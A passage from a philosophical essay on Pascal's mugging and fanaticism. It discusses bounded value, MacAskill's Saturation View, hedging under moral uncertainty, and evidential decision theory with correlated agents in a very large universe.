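Another reply is that the 10⁴⁰th beautiful planet would be much like the ones before it, and near-duplicates add little value. The Saturation View is a theory of value based on this idea, but it concerns welfare rather than planets. MacAskill represents possible types of experience as points on a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. As similar experiences accumulate, the light in that area approaches a maximum. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

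In a simplified version with nine types, the brightness of each cell is x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of welfare that reaches it. Copies of a single experience can light at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6 however many there are. The total value of a varied world can approach 9. In a reply to readers in *The Saturation View*, MacAskill stresses that duplicates are not worthless and that a second exact copy adds almost as much as the first.

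But variety alone doesn't produce a ceiling. The simplified theory has one because nine is a finite number. With infinitely many equally valuable types, far enough apart on the landscape, a mugger could keep adding the same value by creating something new each time. Forethought's draft prevents this by separately assuming that the maximum values of all the regions have a finite total. MacAskill says one could argue for this assumption independently or accept it because the resulting theory is attractive.

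A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why the value of similar experiences should have a maximum, when it could instead grow logarithmically, which would also give diminishing returns. The difference matters because taking the logarithm of 3↑↑↑↑3 removes only one layer from its tower of exponents, so the result is still enormous.

Even with both assumptions, the ceiling may be very high. MacAskill suggests that lighting a region halfway might take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies, and that the best possible world would contain trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If brightness follows a formula like x/(x + 10³⁶), each region can hold as much value as 10³⁶ first experiences. With 10²⁴ regions, the ceiling is around 10⁶⁰ such experiences. A 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of getting close to that ceiling would be worth ten billion first experiences, so the agent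 will still accept gambles with a tiny chance of success, as it would under any very high ceiling.

The theory's limit also applies only to things that can have welfare. MacAskill suggests that the original *David* may owe its special value to the new type of experience it made possible, which would bring art under the limit as long as somebody sees it. One could instead construct a second landscape for objects, but its limit might be even higher. A picture made of a million dots, each in one of 16.7 million colors, can take about 10 to the power 7.2 million different forms. Even if almost all of them are ugly, enough might be beautiful to tempt an agent at any odds a mugger is likely to mention, and a larger picture could take even more forms.

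Variety is used here to limit impersonal goods, but it looks like an impersonal good itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that replacing a uniform world with a varied one can make somebody worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that if we deny that such a change can be an improvement, we must also deny that nature, art or knowledge has value beyond welfare. Anyone who accepts his reply has accepted one good that benefits nobody, and needs a reason to think that the others are bounded too.

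### Impersonal goods as tie-breakers

One could use impersonal goods only to choose between options that are equally good for people. Moore comes close to this when he says that the pursuit of beauty must always give way to the pursuit of some greater good that is "equally attainable". But a certain good and an unlikely one are not equally attainable, and Moore doesn't say what to do when the odds differ.

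Under a strict tie-breaking rule, the agent won't sacrifice anyone's welfare for planets, however many the mugger promises. But the rule makes welfare lexically superior to beauty, so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of giving someone a moment's pleasure outweighs the certain survival of every beautiful thing that no one will see. The agent also remains fanatical whenever welfare is equal. She would choose a 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ beautiful planets over the certainty of one.

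Putting a ceiling on the impersonal term removes the problem completely, and some goods give us a reason to do so. Frankena's list includes harmony and the just distribution of goods, and a perfectly just distribution can't be made more just. The beauty of Moore's world lies partly in its proportions, which a second identical world wouldn't improve. There is no such reason for knowledge or the number of surviving species, so a defender who puts a ceiling on their value anyway is assuming what she needed to show.

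### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about whether anything can be good without being good for someone. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, notes that much of the debate is about whether the concepts of being good for someone and being simply good make sense. An argument that simple goodness makes no sense could remove the impersonal term. The philosopher P. T. Geach held that calling something simply good is ungrammatical, and if he was right, Moore's claim about the two worlds has no clear meaning. But showing that the concept makes sense would not establish that unseen beauty has value. As Hurka makes clear, a hedonist can accept the concept and say that only pleasure is simply good.

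Defending the impersonal term therefore requires judgements about cases, and defending an unlimited term requires cases that involve different amounts. Moore compared a beautiful world with an ugly one. It would be more useful here to compare one unseen beautiful world with two, and then a million with two million, with no two alike. If each new world seems to add as much as the last, a limit on counting persons does not stop fanaticism. If people who accept Moore's original judgement find that further worlds add less and less, that is some evidence for a ceiling on impersonal value, though it does not rule out slow growth without limit.

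## Uncertainty about whether the limit is correct

None of the arguments for a ceiling on numbers, intensity, duration or impersonal goods is conclusive, so an agent who accepts a ceiling should probably still have some doubt about it. If she hedges against the chance that value is unlimited, tiny probabilities of enormous value can again determine her choices, even though she thinks a ceiling very probably exists.

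In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a way of hedging called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for doing it. For each theory, the agent multiplies the act's choiceworthiness by her credence in the theory (how probable she thinks it is). She then adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total.

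Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes someone who could lie to avoid a trivial awkward moment. She has a credence of ⅓ in Kant's ethics, which rates honesty at 10 and the lie at −100, and ⅔ in utilitarianism, which rates honesty at 1 and the lie at 2. Honesty scores ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 1 = 4, and the lie scores ⅓ × (−100) + ⅔ × 2 = −32. She should therefore be honest, although she thinks it more likely that she ought to lie. This seems reasonable, like insuring a house against an unlikely fire.

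### A one-in-a-thousand doubt

Now suppose an agent has a credence of 0.999 in a capped view and 0.001 in the total view, which has no limit. To compare the two, let saving one ordinary life today count as 1 unit on both. A stranger offers a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of creating 10²⁰ happy lives, in return for something worth 1,000 units. On the capped view, the new lives add almost nothing, so accepting loses 1,000. The expected choiceworthiness of accepting is about

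0.001 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10²⁰ − 1,000 = 10⁷ − 1,000

so she should accept. She would refuse only if her credence in the total view were below about one in ten million, and the stranger could lower that figure to one in 10¹⁷ by promising 10³⁰ lives. A ceiling on value as a whole is no safer than a cap on persons, since she can doubt that too.

Doubt about whether a leverage penalty is correct also weakens its effect. Suppose the penalty gives the stranger at most a 100/N chance of affecting N people, but the agent has a credence of 0.001 that only the complexity of his story matters, in which case his chance is 10⁻¹⁸. Averaging the two chances, weighted by her credences, gives him a chance of at least 10⁻²¹, however large N is. If he promises to save 10³⁰ lives, the expected number saved is at least a billion.

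### When the total view takes over

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider an agent who divides her credence between the total view, averaging, capped views and person-affecting views. They show that in a wide range of cases, as the number of people at stake grows, the total view eventually determines what she should do, however little credence she gives it.

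Adding one person at level 1 to a population whose average is 100 is always a gain of 1 on the total view. On averaging it is a loss, but the loss shrinks as the population grows. Suppose we give the total view a credence of 0.001 and averaging the rest, and count one point of average welfare the same as one point of total welfare. Adding the person is then an improvement once the population reaches about 99,000. This reverses the judgement behind the cap, which is that extra people matter more when there are few.

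Greaves and Ord also try realistic numbers. Suppose humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that people alive today could reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. On the total view, the expected gain is equivalent to 700 million lives and the loss to 7 million, while on a person-affecting view only the loss counts. The stakes are therefore 99 times as high on the total view, which prevails if our credence in it is more than about 1% of our credence in the person-affecting view. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of the stakes is 100 million to one.

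Critical-level views may also influence what an uncertain agent does in very large populations because, like the total view, they put no limit on value. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if her welfare is above some level. An agent with a credence of 40% in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 5 will act, in very large populations, as if the critical level were 1. If a mugger offered to create enough lives with welfare below 1, she would pay him not to create them.

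She also has to accept something close to the repugnant conclusion. A large enough population living just above her averaged critical level ranks above any smaller population of excellent lives, even if she is nearly certain that the larger population is worse. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's mugging and think it might justify changing the method of hedging. But they think the extinction case is more like buying insurance, since nobody who knows the state of population ethics should give the total and critical-level views a credence below about 1%.

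### Giving theories an equal say

These results depend on how we match the theories' units. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if we matched averaging and the total view at a population of 10¹⁰⁰, averaging would decide almost every real choice. Matching them there wouldn't stop Yudkowsky's mugger, because 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than 10¹⁰⁰.

One could instead adjust the units so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this can also produce fanaticism. In their example, Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best option is saving 10 billion lives and the worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If we match these ranges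 over all possible decisions, a single lie counts as much as 10 billion lives of agony. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

They prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread over all the options and not just the two extremes. For each theory, we subtract the average value of the options and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose the agent can accept the stranger's offer, do nothing, or save 1,000 people:

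| Option | Capped view | Total view | Capped view, normalized | Total view, normalized | Weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | −1,000 | 10¹⁰ | −1.22 | 1.41 | −1.22 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| Save 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.71 | 1.22 |

She should save the 1,000 people. Promising 10⁴⁰ lives would not change the normalized figures, and she would need a credence of about 54% in the total view to accept the offer.

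Baker objects that normalization also hides differences that should matter. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and to Dudeism, a light-hearted religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. Surely she should give much more time and money to charity than to bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalization gives Dudeism equal weight. When there are only two options, it always makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so in the extinction case a credence of 49% in the total view would make no difference to the choice.

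Normalizing over a larger set of options would let the stakes count for more. If one option out of a million has an enormous value and the rest are nearly equal, it scores about 1,000 standard deviations above the average. A credence of 0.001 could then matter, but a mugger still couldn't gain by naming a larger prize. It is hard to say which options belong in the set. MacAskill and colleagues also propose variance normalization only for theories whose values can't otherwise be compared, so it doesn't apply if a life saved is a common unit.

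*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a blog post by Bentham's Bulldog (2025), suggests that the total view can dominate without a common unit. In its example, someone thinks value is equally likely to be bounded or unbounded. She would prefer 10 billion units if value is unbounded to 50,000 units if it is bounded. If value is unbounded, a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value is better than the 10 billion units, so by transitivity it also beats the 50,000. A reader, Michael O'Connor, objected that value can't be counted like apples. The blogger replied that the argument needs only some outcome on one theory to be clearly better than some outcome on the other. That seems right, but normalization rejects the first preference. If the 10 billion units and the 50,000 units were the only two options, normalization would make them equally good.

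### Favorites and bargains

An agent could avoid comparing theories by acting on the one she thinks most likely. Greaves and Ord object that if she has only 10% credence in that theory, she may choose an act that she is 90% sure is much worse than another. Which theory she acts on also depends on how she divides them up. If she has 60% credence in a cap and 40% in the total view, she acts on the cap. But if she counts two caps of different heights as separate theories, with 30% credence in each, she acts on the total view.

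She could also imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what she should do. This may protect her from the stranger, though a delegate for the total view would presumably trade away every other issue to win this one. Bargaining also does not entirely avoid the problem of units. The online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that two standard solutions to bargaining problems, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, are themselves ways of normalizing utilities. It adds that every efficient method of normalizing can be manipulated by misreporting the strength of a theory's preferences, unless one theory alone determines the choice.

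### Borrowing from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism arises with ordinary uncertainty too, not only with moral uncertainty, and they expect the best solution for ordinary uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty as well. Baker doubts this, because a solution that puts a ceiling on value fails as soon as the agent gives any credence to a theory on which value has no ceiling.

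A more promising idea is to put a ceiling on how much any theory's verdict can count. Baker considers a moderate theory that rates two acts at 10 and 5, and a fanatical one that rates them at 5 and 1,000,000. With a credence of 0.00001 in the fanatical theory, the second act has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 15 against 10. We can instead convert each rating x into a utility with the formula

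U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

which is close to x for small ratings but never goes above 100 or below −100. The acts then have expected utilities of about 9.97 and 5, so the first is better.

This works, but like other ceilings, it treats very different large stakes as nearly equal. Suppose one theory, with a credence of 49%, has 100,000 units at stake, and an opposing theory, with a credence of 51%, has 10,000. The formula turns both stakes into about 100, so the second theory wins.

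The agent may also doubt that she should use the formula. Suppose she is 99% sure of it but thinks there is a 1% chance that she should maximize expected choiceworthiness without it. If the fanatical theory assigns its favored act a value of a billion, that act is better by about 10,000 units under plain maximizing and worse by about 5 under the formula. If she weighs the two methods by her credence in each, she should choose the fanatical act. Doubt about which decision theory is correct can have similar effects. Baker notes that we have no accepted theory of how to handle this kind of doubt, so she need not weigh the methods this way. She could instead hold that people should follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure what it is.

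Others say we may ignore possibilities we know to be false, such as a mugger's magic powers. Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. For any theory there is another that gives the same verdicts for the same reasons but makes everything a billion times more important, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule it out. But such theories can support either side. In the stranger's case, a credence of one in 100,000 in a capped view with stakes 10¹⁰ times higher would add an expected loss of 10⁸ units, more than the 10⁷ she stood to gain. If she is equally open to a total view magnified by the same amount, the extra factor cancels out.

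### Trimming and medians

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism for rules that combine moral theories. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and acts we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that override all the others in ranking the acts. The paper proves that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero. The proof adds one theory with credence k and makes the gaps between its ratings 1/k times as large as they would otherwise need to be. Weighting by credence multiplies these gaps by k, which cancels the increase, so the low credence makes no difference. Maximin, which judges an act by the lowest rating any theory gives it, is also k-fanatical for every k above zero.

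They propose two alternatives. One drops the theories that rate an act highest and those that rate it lowest, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. They prove that this trimmed rule is not fanatical at credences up to k but is fanatical at any higher credence. In their example, a firefighting robot can help one collapsed person or try to reach four others who may not be there. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.99, slightly favors trying to reach the four, while a theory of strict duties, with a credence of 0.01, strongly favors helping the one. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects helping the one. Trimming up to a credence of 0.1 at each end removes the duty theory, so the robot tries to reach the four.

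The other alternative ranks acts by their median rating, with each theory weighted by its credence. It is not fanatical at any credence below one half, but it ignores the stakes. If an agent is 51% sure of a cap, the total view has no influence on her. The proof is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only a case in which one theory has more than half the credence. Szabo and colleagues recommend a compromise between sensitivity to stakes and to credence, probably trimming with a moderate k.

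### Must the weighing have a bound too?

If the agent maximizes expected choiceworthiness on a common scale, a bound on value protects her from fanaticism only if she is certain that value can't exceed it. Being certain that some bound exists isn't enough. Suppose she has a credence of ½ that the bound is 2 units, ¼ that it is 4, ⅛ that it is 8, and so on. Reaching the bound, wherever it is, then has an expected value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St. Petersburg game, so her weighted sum of the theories is unbounded even though each theory is bounded.

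She therefore needs to limit how much a theory can influence her, or not hedge between theories. But it is hard to set a limit that allows insurance and rules out muggings. Suppose she has a credence of 5% in the total view and 95% in a person-affecting view, and she wants to reduce the risk of extinction in Greaves and Ord's example. With Baker's formula, she needs a ceiling of more than about 130 million units instead of 100. With that ceiling, even a credence of 0.001 in the total view makes the stranger's offer worth at least 130,000 units, so she accepts it and gives up 1,000.

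The formula can't separate the two cases because the total view has already multiplied the lives by their probability. On that view, reducing the risk of extinction is worth about 7 × 10⁸ and the stranger's offer is worth 10¹⁰, and the formula uses only these totals. Trimming up to a credence of 1% would remove the total view if she gave it 0.1%, but would keep it in both choices if she gave it 5%. To refuse the stranger while still acting to reduce the risk of extinction, she would have to change how the total view itself treats tiny probabilities.

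## Influence through correlated decisions in a very large world

So far, an agent's choices have mattered only through what they cause. On some theories of choice, she should also consider her choice as evidence about people she can't affect. A very large universe may contain an enormous number of people who reason as she does, so her choices could have enormous stakes even without a mugger.

### Causing an outcome and being evidence for it

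*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) explains the two main theories with a moral version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. You can take box B alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put ten doses in box B if she expected you to take it alone, or left it empty if she expected you to take both.

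Causal decision theory tells you to choose by what your act would cause. Since you can't change what is in box B, taking both boxes saves one extra life. Evidential decision theory tells you to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Taking box B alone is strong evidence that it is full, so the expected numbers of lives saved are:

Box B alone: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

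Taking box B alone is therefore better by 8.8 lives under evidential theory, while taking both boxes is better by 1 life under causal theory. More philosophers support causal theory, and they can say that anyone who takes only box B leaves a dose behind for the sake of good news.

Suppose that someone in a distant galaxy faces the same choice and reasons much as you do. You can't affect her, but if you take one box, that is evidence that she will too. Gloor (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* that deterministic reasoners who follow the same procedure in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions. On evidential decision theory, if you are an altruist, you should therefore count the lives she saves as well as the lives you save.

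There may be very many such people. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, adds that several leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe in which every local arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often. Infinitely many duplicates of you would then face your present choice.

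A critic might reply that you learn about these people from your own desires, which you know before you choose, so you learn nothing more about them by choosing. Wilkinson answers that people like you also tend to respond to their desires as you do, and that you find out how you respond only by choosing.

A leverage penalty doesn't limit influence through correlated decisions. Hanson argued that few people can be solely responsible for the fates of many others. But the choices of any number of people can be evidence about one another. If a million people choose alike, each person's choice is evidence of what all the others choose.

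### Cooperating with strangers

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that people in distant civilizations could cooperate without making contact. Suppose you care about art, and equally many distant people care about knowledge. Each person can produce 2 units of what she values herself or 3 units of what the other group values. Whatever the others do, you get more art by producing it yourself. Under causal decision theory, everyone should therefore serve her own values, and each group gets 2 units per person. If everyone served the other group's values, each group would get 3. If the two groups reason alike, your decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

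Suppose your cooperating raises the probability of cooperation by d₁ for each person who shares your values and by d₂ for each person in the other group. For each person in a group, you can then expect to gain 3d₂ units of art and lose 2d₁. Cooperating is therefore better only if d₂ is more than two-thirds of d₁, however many people there are. The argument may fail if people with different values also tend to reason differently.

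Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats the question as a bargaining problem among people who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He shows that all cooperators must maximize the same weighted sum of utility functions to reach an outcome where no one could gain without someone else losing. They must also settle on the weights without talking. Treutlein argues against setting the weights implicitly by normalizing everyone's utilities. He suggests that the cooperators might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. It is also a "dependency equilibrium", which roughly means that each party does best given what her own act indicates about the others' acts.

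This creates a problem for someone who caps how many persons she counts. Some of the people she cooperates with may value every additional happy life equally, so the sum she maximizes will include their uncapped total. Even if their total is weighted at only one in a million, a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of 10²⁰ happy lives adds 10,000 units to the sum. She could then have to accept gambles with tiny chances of success on their behalf, although she is certain that her own cap is correct. The Nash solution would partly protect her, because it weights each party's utility in inverse proportion to that party's gain.

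### The evidentialist's wager

Even someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably correct may have to take distant agents into account. MacAskill and colleagues argue that she should hedge between causal and evidential decision theory, weighting each by her credence in it. They support this with two cases. In the first, the predictor may have put a million doses of the cure in the opaque box, and the other box contains a stick of gum. Most of us would leave the gum. In the second, the opaque box may contain a million doses and the gum, and the other box certainly contains another million doses. Here it seems right to take both boxes. Evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box in each case, and causal theory recommends taking both boxes in each, so neither theory fits both judgements. We seem to follow the theory on which more is at stake.

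Suppose an agent has 99% credence in causal theory and 1% in evidential theory, and the two theories recommend different acts. Suppose also that N agents, including her, are certain to choose alike, and that each has 1 unit at stake on either theory. Under causal theory, only her own unit counts, so the stakes weighted by her credence are 0.99. Under evidential theory, all N units count, so the weighted stakes are 0.01 × N. Evidential theory therefore outweighs causal theory if N is more than 99.

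In the moral version of Newcomb's problem, evidential theory already has 8.8 times as much at stake, so other agents need to increase its stakes only by a factor of 11.25. These agents don't have to be duplicates of her. If her choice made each of them one percentage point more likely to choose the same way, 1,025 would be enough. Unlike in the trade between art and knowledge, a large number of agents can make up for a weak correlation here, because everyone is trying to save lives.

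MacAskill and colleagues argue that this way of comparing the theories does not favor evidential theory from the start, because both theories value outcomes in the same way and differ only in which probabilities they use. They also note that correlations can reduce the stakes for evidential theory. In their example, you can take one box or two and will give the money to charity. You have an evil twin who always chooses as you do, but with half as much money, and whose donations counteract the good that yours do. On evidential theory, the twin halves the advantage of taking one box, from $9,600 to $4,800, while on causal theory the advantage of taking both stays at $10,000.

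The wager is less convincing if the universe is infinite. As we consider larger regions around the agent, the stakes on evidential decision theory grow without limit, so MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an agent with any credence in the theory above zero should act on it. Even one chance in 10³⁰ would be enough. This is fanaticism about decision theories, and anyone who refuses to pay muggers has similar grounds for refusing this wager. The agent can also doubt whether she should hedge at all, which leads to a regress that MacAskill and colleagues call a major challenge.

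### When a long shot is almost certain to succeed

Correlated decisions also change the risk of a long shot for someone who fully accepts evidential decision theory. If 10²⁰ people choose alike, the expected value of each option is multiplied by 10²⁰, so the same option still has the higher expected value, but the risk of taking the long shot can almost disappear.

Suppose that each of these people can save one life for certain or take an independent 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives. If they all gamble, the expected number of successes is

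10²⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁵

with a standard deviation of only about 316. They save about 10²¹ lives in total, ten times as many as they would by playing safe. The chance that the total falls even 10% short of this is less than one in 10²⁰⁰.

An agent who ignores tiny probabilities should therefore gamble, because gambling is evidence that far more people will almost certainly live. An agent whose utility for saving n lives is n / (n + 1,000,000) should gamble too, although she would refuse the same gamble if she were the only one taking it. But as we saw, for any finite number of agents, some gambles are so unlikely to succeed that all the agents who take them would probably fail.

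Some cautious agents would refuse to gamble no matter how many others chose alike, as long as the number was finite. Wilkinson points out that repetition doesn't change the choices of agents with exponential utility functions. One such function is −2⁻ⁿ, which, as shown earlier, rules out long shots for gains. If all 10²⁰ people play safe, they save N = 10²⁰ lives for certain, and the agent's utility is −2⁻ᴺ. If they all gamble, the chance that they all fail is about one in 10 to the power 43,000. Even that small a chance lowers the agent's expected utility far more than the certainty of saving only 10²⁰ lives does.

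If infinitely many people choose alike, even she should gamble. Wilkinson compares infinite worlds with a principle called Expansionism. To compare two worlds, we start at a point in space and time, add up the differences in value within some distance of it, and let the distance grow. One world is better if, from every starting point, the sum favors it at every large enough distance. If infinitely many people take independent gambles, then by the law of large numbers the option with the higher expected value gives the better world with probability 1. Any theory that recommends an option certain to turn out better must therefore recommend that one. Wilkinson concludes that evidentialists must be risk-neutral in practical moral decisions.

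The agent doesn't have to be sure that the universe is infinite. Suppose that no gain can count for more than 1,000 lives, and that she is either the only one making this choice or one of infinitely many. If she is alone, gambling almost certainly loses one life, but if she isn't, it gains the full 1,000. She should gamble if the probability that she has infinitely many counterparts is above about one in 1,000. Wilkinson grants that a low enough ceiling on utility would let her refuse, but he thinks a ceiling that low would have to reflect an extreme attitude to risk.

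### When everyone depends on the same fact

Repetition removes the risk only if the gambles are sufficiently independent. Suppose instead that all 10²⁰ gambles depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether the laws of physics allow a certain kind of machine. If that fact has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, everyone succeeds with that probability, and otherwise everyone fails. The agent still faces a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and adding more people only makes the payoff larger.

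Wilkinson responds to the problem of dependent outcomes with a version of the law of large numbers that allows for them. It requires the correlation between outcomes to fade towards zero as the agents get further apart. He thinks this requirement is plausible, because what happens to us should be weaker and weaker evidence about what happens to people further away.

That seems right for rescues, where success depends on local matters such as the weather, but wrong for most muggings. Suppose there is one chance in 10¹⁰ that anyone can have a mugger's magic powers, and that, if anyone can, one mugger in 100,000 keeps his promise. Each victim has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success, as before. If the powers are possible, about 10¹⁵ of the 10²⁰ victims succeed, but there is still only one chance in 10¹⁰ that any of them does. With so many victims, the uncertainty about each mugger's honesty averages out,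 but the uncertainty about magic does not, because all the victims share it. The correlation between any two victims' outcomes is only about 0.00001, but the argument fails because that correlation is the same at every distance.

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, describes a payoff that depends on a shared fact of this kind. In *Beyond astronomical waste*, Dai (2018) suggests that people who give total utilitarianism at least some credence should look beyond the resources of our universe. Our universe can't support anything like 3↑↑↑3 human lifetimes, but a richer one might. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure physically exists. If so, Dai points out, there are probably many simulations of our universe inside universes with far more computing power. People in those simulations might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in its operators'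 psychology, or the operators might deliberately let them out.

If we are in many such simulations, our decision to look for a way out is also a decision by all our counterparts. But if no richer universe exists, they all fail. An evidentialist who doubts that a richer universe exists therefore still has a low probability of success, however many counterparts she may have.

### Copies in short-lived simulations

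Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that correlated copies can also reduce the importance of long shots. Some altruists think that nearly all the value of our actions lies in their effects over the next billion years. Tomasik points out that most copies of us may live in simulations that end fairly soon. If so, those copies can't shape the distant future, but they can still help those around them. An agent who sees herself as deciding for all her copies has to count that help in every simulation.

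Tomasik estimates how many times more important it is to aim at the far future than to help now:

(T × D) / (E/N + F)

E is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, and N is the average amount that civilizations like ours will later produce. F is the fraction of that later experience made up of detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space. T is how much more a unit of future experience matters, because it may be more intense or easier to improve. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the distant future.

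Tomasik sets T at 10⁴, D at 10⁻³ and F at 10⁻⁶, and suggests that E/N might be below 10⁻³⁰. If there were no simulations, F would be 0 and the far future would be at least 10³¹ times as important. With his value of F, it is about 10⁷ times as important, and a larger N makes almost no difference. The inputs are guesses, and the result still favors the far future, but the size of the future is no longer enough to decide the comparison.

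The agent doesn't need to be nearly certain that simulations exist. Tomasik argues that helping now, like influencing the far future, has astronomical stakes, because there may be astronomically many copies of the helper. This is his reply to the argument that only the far future has such stakes if there is any chance that we are not in a simulation.

### Opponents and infinite totals

People who reason as the agent does may want the opposite of what she wants. If 60% of the people who choose as she does share her aims and 40% work equally hard against them, only the 20% difference counts in her favor. In the wager with 1% credence, she would then need more than 495 correlated agents instead of more than 99.

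Other people may be anti-correlated with her, so that her choosing one act is evidence that they will choose the other. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if these people exactly balanced those who choose as she does. If they were the majority, evidential theory would recommend the opposite act, and the stakes would still be enormous. Wilkinson argues that they are probably a minority, because the people she knows who resemble her don't tend to do the opposite of what she does, and she has no reason to think her circle is unusual. This argument is less reassuring about evil twins, since evidence that distant people reason as we do is not evidence that they share our values.

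Infinite totals are harder to compare, because infinitely many people save the same infinite number of lives whether they save ten each or one each. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the options region by region, much as Wilkinson does. But this makes the ranking depend on where people are. If we rearrange the same people, without changing anyone's welfare, so that the lives saved by anti-correlated agents are always nearer, the other option can rank higher in the larger regions.

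One could avoid this by holding that two worlds are equally good if the same people exist in both and each person has the same welfare in both, wherever those people are. MacAskill and colleagues cite Amanda Askell's proof that a principle of this kind, together with some plausible assumptions, implies that many infinite worlds are incomparable. An evidentialist who accepts that result may be unable to rank the long shot against the safe option, in which case Wilkinson's argument gives her no reason to gamble.

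### A population cap in a crowded universe

A causal decision theorist can ignore everyone who merely chooses as she does. But if she caps the number of persons, she can't ignore how many people there are. Suppose that value is g(n) times average welfare, and that so many people exist that g has practically reached its ceiling, G. The background population, whom her choice doesn't affect, consists of B people with an average welfare of a. Adding m people at welfare w then changes the value of the world by

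G × m × (w − a) / (B + m)

When m is far below B, the denominator stays close to B, so doubling m almost doubles the change. The agent therefore treats extra people much as someone without a cap would. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, both averaging and capped views of this type converge on a critical-level view with critical level a.

Suppose B is 10²⁰ and the new people would be better off than average. A 10⁻¹⁴ chance of adding 10¹⁵ of them is then worth about ten times as much as adding one for certain, so the agent takes the gamble. If B were only 10,000, with g still at its ceiling, adding one person for certain would be worth about ten billion times as much as the gamble.

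The cap still gives some protection, because however many people a mugger promises, the change in value can't exceed G × (w − a), which is about B times the value of adding one person. If B is 10²⁰, the agent won't give up one sure extra life for any chance below one in 10²⁰. If the background is infinite, this protection disappears too. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that capped views should then agree exactly with the additive theories they converge on, at least when our choices affect only finitely many people.

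They estimate the background from life on Earth. If at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and a tenth of them die each year, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. A similar estimate for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Some readers suggested that simple animals should count for less. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, taking mice as typical, reduces 6.6 × 10¹⁷ to about 10¹³.

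A cap that counts only persons would exclude these animals and leave about 10¹¹ past humans. A larger background would then have to come from other planets. The universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if civilizations are common, most people live where we can't affect them. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this than in their estimate for animals.

Even the more cautious estimate for mammals can reverse a choice. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. Under averaging, if nobody else exists, raising them all to 2 is better than adding any number of people at 1.5. But if there are also 6.6 × 10¹⁷ animals with an average welfare of 0, adding just seven billion people at 1.5 is better than raising the ten billion to 2.

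Under rank discounting, by contrast, the size of the background population doesn't affect how much more a crowd is worth than one person, as long as the new people are better off than everyone else. But Tarsney and Thomas show that rank discounting implies what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. If enough people already have slightly better lives, adding one excellent life can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives would make up for it.

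Evidential theory changes the results again, because the people whom correlated agents might create are no longer part of the background. Suppose that the 10²⁰ people include 10⁸ agents who choose alike. Each can add one person for certain or take a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of adding 10¹⁵:

| Theory and type of gamble | Value of gambling compared with playing safe |
|---|---|
| Causal theory | About 10 times |
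| Evidential theory, independent gambles | About 10 times |
| Evidential theory, gambles that all depend on one fact | About 1/100 |

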